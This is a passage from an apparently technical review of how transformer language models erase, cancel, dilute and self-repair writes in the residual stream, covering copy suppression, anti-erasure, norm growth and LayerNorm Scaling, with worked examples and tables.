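An erasing component reads a normalised copy of the stream, which makes exact erasure difficult. Suppose the stream contains a write v, and normalisation divides the stream by a scale s. A head that reads v/s and has a fixed gain of 10 will write −10v/s. The share of v that remains is

$$1 - \frac{10}{s}$$

| Normalising scale | What the head writes | What remains of v |
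|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.25v | −25% |
| 10 | −v | 0% |
| 12 | −0.83v | 17% |

At a scale of 8, the head overshoots and leaves a component in the opposite direction. The head's weights are the same for every token but the scale varies, so exact erasure is possible only if the model can predict the scale or otherwise compensate for it.

Erasure in GELU-4L is similarly imprecise. In a quarter of cases, the six heads together removed less than 70% of L0H2's output, and in another quarter they wrote more than 112.8% of it in the opposite direction. Variation in the scale could explain this spread, though Janiak and colleagues didn't test it. Erasing a write in several steps would reduce the error. In the example with a scale of 12, a second head in the next layer with the same gain would reduce the remaining 17% to about 3% if the scale stayed the same.

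A different architecture could avoid the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) proposes Ledger Residuals, which split the residual stream in two. Sublayers can erase from one stream, D, but can only append to the other, which is the only one that the output matrix reads. Erasing along a learned direction k replaces D with

$$D - \beta \odot (k^\top D)\,k$$

before the new write, where the gate β controls how much to erase. If k has length 1 and the gate is fully open, this removes everything along k, however long D is. A standard pre-norm transformer has no such operation and must learn to approximate it. It may also leave old writes in place and outweigh them with larger ones.

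### Cancelling an effect without deleting the write

A later component can also cancel a write's effect on the prediction while leaving most of the write in the stream. For example, if a head writes (3, 4) and a token's logit depends only on the first coordinate, the write adds 3 to the logit.

| Response of a later component | What remains of the write | Effect on the logit | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
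| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 1 |
| Writes (−3, −4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Writes (−3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 16/25 = 0.64 |

The last two responses have the same effect on the logit, but only one deletes what the earlier layer wrote. After the other, later layers can still read the second coordinate.

The attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is the best-understood example of a component that cancels predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head mainly prevents the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

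McDougall and colleagues first checked this explanation against the head's weights. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

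The prediction of "love" makes L10H7 attend to the earlier occurrence of the word, and the head computes its output from that occurrence. It therefore opposes the prediction regardless of which components made it, and anything else those components wrote can remain. The heads in GELU-4L instead read another component's output and write its negative.

Some MLP neurons also suppress particular predictions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to find how the neuron changes the logit of every token. Suppression neurons sharply lower the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One in GPT-2 Medium suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

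Surprisingly, suppression neurons are far more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and so help keep the model from being overconfident. If that is right, they mainly adjust predictions rather than free up space in the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer that reduces the effect of every earlier write on the output without cancelling any of them. It has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. When they increased its activation, the scale of the final normalisation rose sharply, which shrank the differences between all the logits but mostly preserved the rank of the correct token.

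### Words that lose their tokens

Information can also become unreadable without any sign of which component removed it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied words and names made up of several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning.

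Linear probes were trained on 428,000 tokens of text to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream, then tested on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At the last token of the prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped steeply in the early layers, but it didn't at other tokens. The same drop occurred at the end of multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b.

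Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. They used the drop in accuracy to search text for sequences that the model treats as units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles were multi-token words or names, but the search missed the great majority of them. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, though some of the others were common phrases such as "gold medalists".

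The drop in accuracy is compatible with erasure but doesn't establish it. The probes were trained on ordinary text, where most tokens are not the last token of a name. If the model moves a token's identity to a different direction at the end of names, the probes will not detect it, even though it is still in the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues also didn't identify any component that writes the negative of the token's original vector. Finding one would require the kind of test that Janiak and colleagues ran on GELU-4L.

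### Why ablation can underestimate a write

If later layers partly cancel a write, removing the write also removes the cancellation. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the neuron no longer subtracts anything. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation.

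*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that late MLPs in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, often lower the probability of the most likely token. They lower it less when the attention layers that promote the token are removed. When one attention layer is removed, another can also increase its own contribution. Chinchilla 7B shows this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was the reason models learn self-repair.

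McDougall and colleagues measured how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair in one task. GPT-2 Small has to predict "John" in sentences where John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives something to someone. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the name. Ablating them left L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which hadn't been erasing anything. They hardly contribute in normal operation but start copying the name when the usual heads don't.

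Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair across ordinary text. They replaced the output of single attention heads with their output on unrelated text, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, as measured by DLA. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models were partly repaired in this way. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and the logit sometimes rose after an ablation.

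Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a write usually shortens the stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller scale and all the other contributions grow. With S for the scale before the ablation and S′ for the scale afterwards, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head lowers the scale from 51 to 50, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The smaller scale makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss, even if no later head or MLP responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this as a rough indication.

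They also ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated the most usually wrote against the prediction in the normal run and did so less after the ablation, as expected under anti-erasure. These neurons differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

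Rushing and Nanda measured effects on logits, so their results don't show that these neurons delete all of the head's output. The neurons may cancel only the part that affects the prediction. A small ablation effect also doesn't show that a later layer computed the feature again, because normalisation, anti-erasure and backup heads can all make the effect small.

### Do larger models erase selectively?

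In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for cancellation between whole layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's combined write had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the next layer's, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. If two adjacent writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 is also a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer cancels a fifth of the first layer's write, far less than the 91% in GELU-4L.

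The cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. To test for causation, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's write before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the strength of the write. When they removed the write, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the removed write instead of against it.

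Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last token, and the next might remove the wrong ones. This would be selective erasure on a large scale, but they say they didn't test it. Their main evidence for selectivity is how a layer responds to small changes along the directions that make up most of the previous layer's write. The layer cancelled changes along some of these directions almost completely and amplified others.

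Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation. Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron writes

$$\phi(g \cdot z)\,(u \cdot z)\,d$$

Here z is the normalised stream, g and u are two sets of input weights, and d is the output direction. The function φ acts as a gate that counts as closed when its input is negative, though common choices of φ then give a slightly negative value instead of zero.

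Suppose d and u point the same way and u · z is 5. If the gate input is 3, the common activation function SiLU gives about 2.86, so the neuron adds about 14 units of the direction it reads. If the gate input is −1, SiLU gives about −0.27, so the neuron subtracts about 1.3 units. In the middle layers of the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 62–83% of gates were closed at any token, and in 53–91% of neurons the output weights pointed broadly the same way as u. Each closed gate has a small effect, but together they shrink most of what the MLP reads.

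To see how much of the cancellation this explains, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's write v from the next MLP's input. This let them split what the next layer writes along v, as a share of v's length, into

$$A + C - D$$

where A comes from attention, C is what the MLP writes along v even without v in its input, and D is how much less it writes along v because v is there. In five of the ten gated models, D exceeded A + C by 0.135 to 0.244, so the next layer cancelled roughly 14–24% of the previous write. Neurons with closed gates accounted for most or all of D in every gated model.

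The MLP shrank the previous layer's write from a different token by as much or slightly more, so the shrinking wasn't specific to the token's own write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the selectivity test on Patrawala and colleagues' model and text. The next layer as a whole opposed a small addition by 33.9% along the previous write, 35.0% along another token's write and 30.6% along a random direction. The mixture of cancelled and amplified directions also appeared for another token's write, so it can't be evidence that the layer detects particular writes and cancels them.

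Dam and Gopalakrishnan then trained two models further while gradually removing the negative part of φ. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine between adjacent layers' writes (measured after removing components common to many tokens) rose from −0.184 to +0.021. The same training with φ unchanged left it at −0.170. Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result. Both models predicted text less well afterwards. Either the negative part is useful to them in some way, or 249 million tokens of training were too few for them to adapt to its removal.

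Models without gated MLPs can also shrink what they read, through a different mechanism. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced this shrinking to active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Gurnee and colleagues had found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons in these models are of this kind, and that most of them are in the first quarter of the layers. These may be the neurons that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw as possible signs of memory management, but a neuron that is active on most tokens is unlikely to remove one particular feature.

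The general shrinking would also pass the two tests that Janiak and colleagues used, since the MLP writes against v and stops when v is removed from its input. Tests for selective erasure therefore also need to compare v with the same component's write at another token or with a random direction. Leaking gates can't explain the result in GELU-4L, where attention heads do the erasing and the MLPs have no gates. But neither Patrawala and colleagues nor Dam and Gopalakrishnan identified both a particular head's write in a larger model and the components that remove most of it, so the GELU-4L result is still unconfirmed in models with more than four layers.

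Selective erasure could still occur in larger models. The shrinking is an average over directions, and in the gated models a fifth to a third of directions grew. A layer could delete a few features completely without changing that average much. Detecting such deletions would require following individual features, for example with SAE latents, and comparing how much of each the next layer removes.

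## Why does the residual stream grow, and does growth drown out early signals?

An early write can lose influence even if no later layer erases it, because its share of the residual stream shrinks as the stream's norm grows. Faster growth dilutes the write in fewer layers.

### How fast the stream grows

In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the norm (length) of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, according to 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts. The rate is nearly constant, so the growth is exponential, and the norm increases almost fivefold over these 36 layers. Most of the other models measured also had long phases of exponential growth, and in GPT-2 Small the norm grew even faster than exponentially.

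The first position in the prompt is an exception. Its norm rises steeply in the early layers, levels off and then falls towards the end. This position can't attend to any other token, so if every prompt starts with the same marker, its stream is always the same and the model can learn the scale it needs to cancel old writes. In some Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the norms of ordinary tokens also fall in the later layers. This is more surprising, because old writes are hard to cancel without knowing the length of the stream.

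Newer models grow too, but at very different rates. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report these figures:

| Model | Growth over the layers they analysed | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.3-fold | 11.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5-fold | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4-fold | 32.6% |

The per-layer rates presumably hold for only part of each model, since growth of 32.6% per layer would increase the norm of the residual stream almost 26,000-fold over Qwen's 36 layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also reports uneven growth, with large changes in norm in the first and last layers and small ones in between.

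Average norms can be misleading because of massive activations, which are single coordinates with values far above the rest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a definition that requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters, which attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. The coordinates that carry them differ between training runs, even with the same architecture and data.

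One token's residual stream can have a much larger norm than the others. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found that the norm at the first position peaks at 310 times the usual level in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and at 11 times in layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one token with 310 times the norm of the others raises the average about fourfold, even if the other 99 don't change. The growth rate for GPT-2 XL leaves out the first position, which avoids most of this distortion. Using medians would too.

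### Why adding writes lengthens the stream

If a layer adds a write w to a stream h, the new norm follows from

$$\lVert h + w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(h, w)$$

A write of norm 10 lengthens a stream of norm 100 to 100.5 if the two are perpendicular, and to 110 if they point the same way. The norm stays at 100 only if the cosine between them is −0.05. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the stream grows unless the writes tend to point against it. Even a slight tendency is enough to stop the growth, which makes the falling norms in Pythia less surprising. The general shrinking that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found in MLPs counteracts growth, but it can't fully explain the difference between models, because GPT-2 has it too and its stream keeps growing.

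Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, use the perpendicular case to explain why the residual stream grows by default. If each of L layers adds an independent write of norm 1, the cosine terms average to zero and the expected squared norm is L, so the norm is about √L. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, also count the starting vector and get √(1 + L).

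This predicts too little growth for GPT-2 XL. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm would increase by a factor of √(42/6) ≈ 2.6 instead of 4.9. Growth per layer would also fall to 1.2% by layer 41 instead of staying at 4.5%.

One reason for the gap is that the writes aren't independent. In GPT-2 XL, writes of the measured sizes would make the stream grow far less than it does if they were uncorrelated with it, and far more if they were perfectly aligned with it, so they must be partly aligned. Figliolia and Millidge consider this natural, because each layer computes its write from the stream. Gahtan and colleagues studied sixteen models, including Qwen3.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1, and also found that the writes of different layers are correlated.

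Alignment can't produce sustained exponential growth by itself, though. Normalisation fixes the scale of what each sublayer reads, so a sublayer's weights set an upper limit on the length of its write. If this limit were the same number c in every layer, the norm could increase by at most c per layer, which is linear growth. For the stream to keep growing by a constant percentage, later layers have to make larger writes than earlier ones. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP writes grow at about the same rate as the stream, and so do the attention writes until about layer 30.

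*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that in pre-norm transformers trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the size of the stream grows at most exponentially with depth. This is only an upper limit, so growth in real models could be slower.

### Is the growth built into the weights?

Later layers might add longer vectors to the stream because they have larger weights. The growth might instead come from something in the stream that normalisation doesn't remove, such as the number of features present. After normalisation, a stream with several features can have the same length as a stream with one. If the stream with several features activates more neurons, the MLP's output will be longer. A model that accumulates features would then add longer vectors in each successive layer, even if its weights were similar throughout.

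Random inputs can distinguish between these explanations because they have no accumulated features. When the MLP in each layer of GPT-2 XL receives random vectors with the same mean and variance, the outputs still grow with depth. In layers 30 to 43, they grow at the same rate as the real MLP writes. For attention, the norm of the matrices that turn a token's stream into a head's write grows at about the same rate as the real writes. Both results suggest at least much of the growth is built into the weights.

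The details of this growth are less clear. Random vectors produce much larger MLP outputs than real streams do, partly because they activate about four times as many neurons. They also produce attention outputs about five times too large, though this calculation ignores where the heads attend. No single weight matrix or bias in the MLPs grows at the expected 4.5% per layer, but the share of active neurons grows at about this rate, at least from layer 5 to layer 20. This share also rises for random inputs, so the rise reflects a property of the weights that their norms alone don't reveal.

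These tests merged the normalisation's learned scales (the α's in RMSNorm, often called gains) with the weights that read from it, so they can't show which of the two grow. Franke and colleagues think the gains are the likely source, because weight decay discourages large weights but training setups often exempt gains from it. In their 0.5-billion-parameter model, deeper layers received residual stream vectors with larger norms. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the gains vary systematically with depth in 16 language models, with about 99% of their dimensions following a shared trajectory. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the gains cause the growth.

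Weight decay does affect the overall scale of activations. McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model, with and without weight decay, from a point where its activations were near their peak. The typical activation kept growing without weight decay but shrank by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. These changes happen over training rather than across layers, so they don't explain why later layers write more than earlier ones.

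Exponential growth may be useful because a model can outweigh an old write more easily than it can cancel it. Each new write only has to be slightly larger than the last. Franke and colleagues and *SiameseNorm* (2026) instead attribute the growth to later layers needing larger writes to have any effect on a stream that is already long. Drowning out old writes is the benefit of growth under the first explanation, but a side effect under the second. Both predict larger writes in later layers, so we can't tell which is right by measuring the growth.

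### How much a write is diluted

Suppose an MLP writes a vector of norm 5 to a residual stream of norm 100. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, its norm is 100 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 432 after 30 layers. The vector's norm is then 1.2% of the stream's, down from 5%. The table compares this with the √L case, assuming each layer writes one independent vector of norm 5.

| Growth of the stream | Norm when the write is added | Norm 30 layers later | Length of the write relative to the stream |
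|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per layer | 100 | 432 | 5% → 1.2% |
| √L, as the 400th write | 100 | 103.7 | 5% → 4.8% |
| √L, as the 10th write | 15.8 | 31.6 | 32% → 16% |
| √L, as the first write | 5 | 27.8 | 100% → 18% |

If the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, every write loses the same fraction of its share of the stream over the next 30 layers. If it grows as √L, the earliest writes lose the largest fraction and later ones lose very little. A model with few layers can therefore dilute its first writes heavily even if every layer writes the same amount.

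Dilution can also make a feature disappear from an SAE. SAEs are trained to minimise squared error, and a write's share of the stream's squared norm shrinks faster than its share of the norm. At 5% of the norm, the write in the example accounts for 0.25% of the squared norm. At 1.2%, it accounts for about 0.013%, so leaving it out barely increases the SAE's error. An SAE at the later layer may therefore have no latent for the feature, even though the full write is still in the stream.

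Researchers use "dilution" for two nearly opposite problems. *First Attentions Last* (2025) argues that growth eventually drowns out information from early layers. *SiameseNorm* addresses late layers, whose writes may be too small to change a stream that has grown large. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) likewise uses "PreNorm dilution" to describe uneven contributions across depth, and changes the architecture to reduce it. Late writes that are small compared with the stream can't quickly drown out early ones, but late writes large enough to matter as much as the early ones did would dilute those early writes faster.

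### Limiting how far back a layer can read

If early writes were effectively lost, later layers should work about as well without them. An experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by letting each sublayer read only the sum of the writes from the last k layers, where k is called the layer horizon. With the shortest horizon, the model's loss was nearly 9. It fell smoothly towards the normal value of 3.14 as the horizon increased, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 Small seemed to have too few layers for a clear horizon.

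At 4.5% growth per layer, a write keeps 64% of its original share of the norm after 10 layers and 33% after 25, so writes of this age still seem to matter a great deal. The curve may be flatter beyond 25 layers because older writes matter less, but it may also be flatter because longer horizons affect fewer layers. A horizon of 25 changes nothing in the first 25 layers, since there are no older writes to remove.

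We can estimate the size of this confound by counting pairs of layers. A 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs in which the later layer could read the earlier layer's write. A horizon of 10 layers cuts off 62% of these pairs, a horizon of 25 cuts off 22%, and a horizon of 40 only 2.5%. The loss would therefore level off at long horizons even if writes of every age were equally useful. A fairer test would apply the limit only from layer 20 onwards and compare horizons of up to 20 layers, so that every horizon affects the same layers.

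As in ablations, removing old writes also makes normalisation enlarge everything that remains, so some of the damage at short horizons may come from giving layers unfamiliar input. A short horizon also wouldn't prove that early information is lost. If layer 13 copies what layer 5 wrote and layer 21 copies it again, layer 30 can use that information with a horizon of only 10.

### What late layers contribute

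Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each layer's contribution directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. With a for the attention write and m for the MLP write, a layer's relative contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert a + m \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

This ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the model. It drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The writes grow with depth, but more slowly than the stream. In the Qwen 3 models, relative contributions shrink less in the late layers, and in Qwen 3 32B they are larger there than in the early layers.

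They also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream it reads. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds a new feature, a negative value suggests that it erases existing features, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative until the middle of the model, where it turns positive again at about the point where the relative contribution drops.

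Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition complicates this interpretation, and that a layer can write new features while strengthening or erasing old ones. The negative values may also come from the general shrinking in gated MLPs rather than from erasing particular features.

To test whether later layers depend on earlier ones, they skipped one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later contributions a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to do important work that other late layers don't build on.

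In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the top. The logit lens points to the same division, because its predictions start to approach the model's final output around the middle. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

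These results give little support to the idea that late layers drown out early ones. Early layers have a larger effect on later computation than late layers, which add relatively little. Qwen 3 32B is an even clearer counterexample. Its early layers seem not to build on each other's results from previous tokens, but from about layer 40 onwards all the earlier computations appear to matter. The early writes couldn't have this effect so late if growth had drowned them out. The evidence is limited because the figures are maxima over tokens and prompts, so they may reflect rare cases.

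Small late contributions don't show that late layers are useless either. Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar the streams after different layers are, and combined the results into a number called effective depth. It is 1 if the streams at all layers are perfectly similar and equals the number of layers L if they are unrelated. Even if every layer's write were unrelated to all the others, the stream would still carry over its old contents, and the effective depth would be only

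$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

or 1.94 for a model with 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below this reference value in the standard measurement, largely because their writes are correlated. Models with random weights scored in the same low range as trained ones, so a low value mostly reflects the architecture and says little about how much each layer computes.

There is some evidence that extra layers bring diminishing returns. Figliolia and Millidge trained models with 18 to 40 layers and the same number of parameters, and found that in the standard models, the total angle through which the stream turned grew less than proportionally with depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling* found that the average update per layer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Smaller updates may mean that deeper models spread the same work over more layers, which is also how Csordás and colleagues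 interpret their results.

### Can a later layer still read a small write?

A later sublayer can still read a write that has become a small share of the norm. Normalisation divides the whole stream by the same number, so the ratio of the write to everything else doesn't change. A sublayer that reads along the write's direction can compensate for the smaller scale with larger weights. In the example with 5% growth, weights 4.3 times as large would restore the original input.

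The amount of unrelated activity along the same direction matters more. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions. If the rest of a stream of norm 100 is spread evenly over them, its typical size along any one direction is 100/√1600 = 2.5. A write of size 5 along that direction is therefore twice as large as the interference. The table shows what may happen over the next 30 layers.

| Case | Share of the norm | Size of the write | Interference along its direction | Ratio |
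|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the write is added | 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Later writes are spread over all directions | 1.2% | 5 | 10.8 | 0.46 |
| Later writes avoid this direction | 1.2% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The early write makes up the same share of the norm in the last two rows, but it becomes hard to read only if later writes are spread over all directions. Larger weights can't help in that case because they also amplify the interference. Real models are probably somewhere between the two cases. Training favors keeping useful directions free of interference, but superposition makes some interference unavoidable.

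The model can also amplify a feature before interference builds up, as MLPs appear to do in the chain of Copenhagen latents that Ameisen and colleagues found. The feature's share of the stream then doesn't shrink, even though the original write's share does. In the extreme case, a layer writes 0.05h, a small copy of the whole stream. The norm and every feature grow by 5%, so the next sublayer receives exactly the same normalised input as before. Writes in GPT-2 XL are partly aligned with the stream, so its features are diluted more slowly than the 4.5% growth rate implies.

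Dhor and Chen offer further evidence that size in one layer is an imperfect guide to later influence. In GPT-2 Small, they used a small number of directions in the stream to predict the stream in later layers. They compared the directions with the most variance with directions from a fitted model of how the stream changes between layers. The advantage of the high-variance directions shrank with distance. On a scale from 0 for the best possible prediction to 1 for random directions, they scored better by 0.48 one layer later and by 0.12 nine layers later. They never did worse, so this doesn't show that small components carry more information.

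### Telling a small share from lost information

Training one linear probe for a feature just after a layer writes it, and another 30 layers later, tests whether the feature is still readable. If both probes are equally accurate, the information has survived, even if the write is now a small share of the residual stream's norm. The later probe may be reading a copy computed by another layer, so the test also requires subtracting the original write from that probe's input. If accuracy then falls, the probe was relying on the original.

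Later layers may not use a feature even if it is still readable. To test whether a late sublayer uses an early write, one can subtract the write from that sublayer's input alone, keep the normalising scale fixed, and measure how much the sublayer's output changes. Subtracting a random vector of the same length gives a baseline. If removing the write changes the output ten times as much as removing the random vector, the sublayer is still using the write, even if the write makes up only 1% of the norm.

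Csordás and colleagues ran a similar test on whole layers. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer without passing the change on further. They found pairs of layers where the later one builds directly on the earlier one. Some of these pairs were far apart, so some writes are still used directly many layers later. However, they didn't use a random vector for comparison or follow individual features.

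Neither test shows whether dilution itself does harm. To test this, one could scale up the early write in the late sublayer's input until it regains its original share of the norm. If the model's predictions improve, dilution was harming them. If they stay the same or get worse, the sublayer's weights had probably already adapted to the smaller signal.

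## What changes when the growth is restrained?

If growth makes early writes harder to read, restraining it should help the model use them, and if growth makes late writes too small to matter, restraining it should make late layers more useful. Several altered architectures can test these predictions, although their designers mostly wanted a lower loss. A lower loss is weak evidence about dilution, because the same changes can also steady training or help gradients (which determine how each weight is updated) reach more layers. Measuring what late layers do, or which early writes they read, gives stronger evidence.

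### Scaling down what each layer reads

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) use "curse of depth" for the finding that late layers in pre-norm models contribute less than early ones, which they attribute to the growth of the stream. Normalisation divides any small change in the stream by the stream's scale σ. When σ is large, a layer barely responds to such a change and passes it on almost unaltered.

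Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ:

$$h' = h + f\!\left(\frac{\text{Norm}(h)}{\sqrt{\ell}}\right)$$

A sublayer with a smaller input tends to write less. Suppose each layer adds one independent write, with a length proportional to its input. After L layers, the squared norm is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L instead of L. For a 32-layer model, this gives:

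| | First write as a share of the final norm | Last write relative to the stream it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 18% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50% | 9% |

In this simple model, scaling protects the early write but halves the relative size of the late one, which makes weak late layers even weaker. Training could compensate by changing the weights.

The mathematical argument of Sun and colleagues doesn't settle the question. They bound how far the layers depart from passing their input on unchanged, and each layer adds a term to the bound proportional to 1/σ. Scaling slows the growth of σ, but it also divides the term by the layer number ℓ. If the variance σ² grows in proportion to depth, the term falls as 1/ℓ^1.5, so late layers add almost nothing to the bound.

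Better evidence comes from measurements on a 130-million-parameter model trained on 2.2 billion tokens. Removing late layers lowered accuracy on school science questions more with scaling than without it. The residual streams at neighbouring layers also differed more with scaling. These results suggest that scaling led late layers to contribute more, at least in this small model.

Late layers could be weak for reasons other than dilution. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared a small pre-norm model with one that normalises the stream itself after each write. At the start of training, gradients were small in the late layers of the pre-norm model and in the early layers of the other. Late pre-norm layers may therefore be weak because they learn less. This explanation overlaps with dilution, since a large σ also shrinks gradients. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* proposes that many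 layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, like repeated noisy measurements. Removing one would then do little harm even if its write were large. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that deeper models had a larger variance in the last layer and less effective layers. That result is compatible with all three explanations.

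### Lower loss without more use of depth

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) retested LayerNorm Scaling with much more training data per parameter. The losses in the first two rows of the table are converted from perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Standard loss | Loss with scaling |
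|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 130M | 2.2B | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1B | 8.9B | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7B | 20B | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 360M | 200B | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1.7B | 400B | 1.96 | 1.97 |

The largest improvement comes from a model trained on about three tokens per parameter, and the improvement disappears at about 235 tokens per parameter. Scaling may mainly speed up early training, though the two groups also used different data and model designs.

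Kapl and colleagues also measured how the models used their layers. They trained a tuned lens for each layer to see how early the final prediction was available, and used a score from Csordás and colleagues to estimate how much each layer influences later tokens. On both measures, the model with scaling relied more on its early layers than the standard model did. This contradicts the claim that scaling makes a model use its late layers more, but it fits the simple calculation above.

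Changing only the training schedule had the opposite effect. The grown models started with a few layers, and copies of layers were repeatedly inserted into the middle during training. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the standard 1.7B model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The better of the two growing methods raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.75% to 18.59%, but its loss was 1.96, the same as the standard model's. So a model can use its late layers more without having a lower loss, and a lower loss, as in the 360M model with scaling, doesn't imply that a model uses its late layers more.

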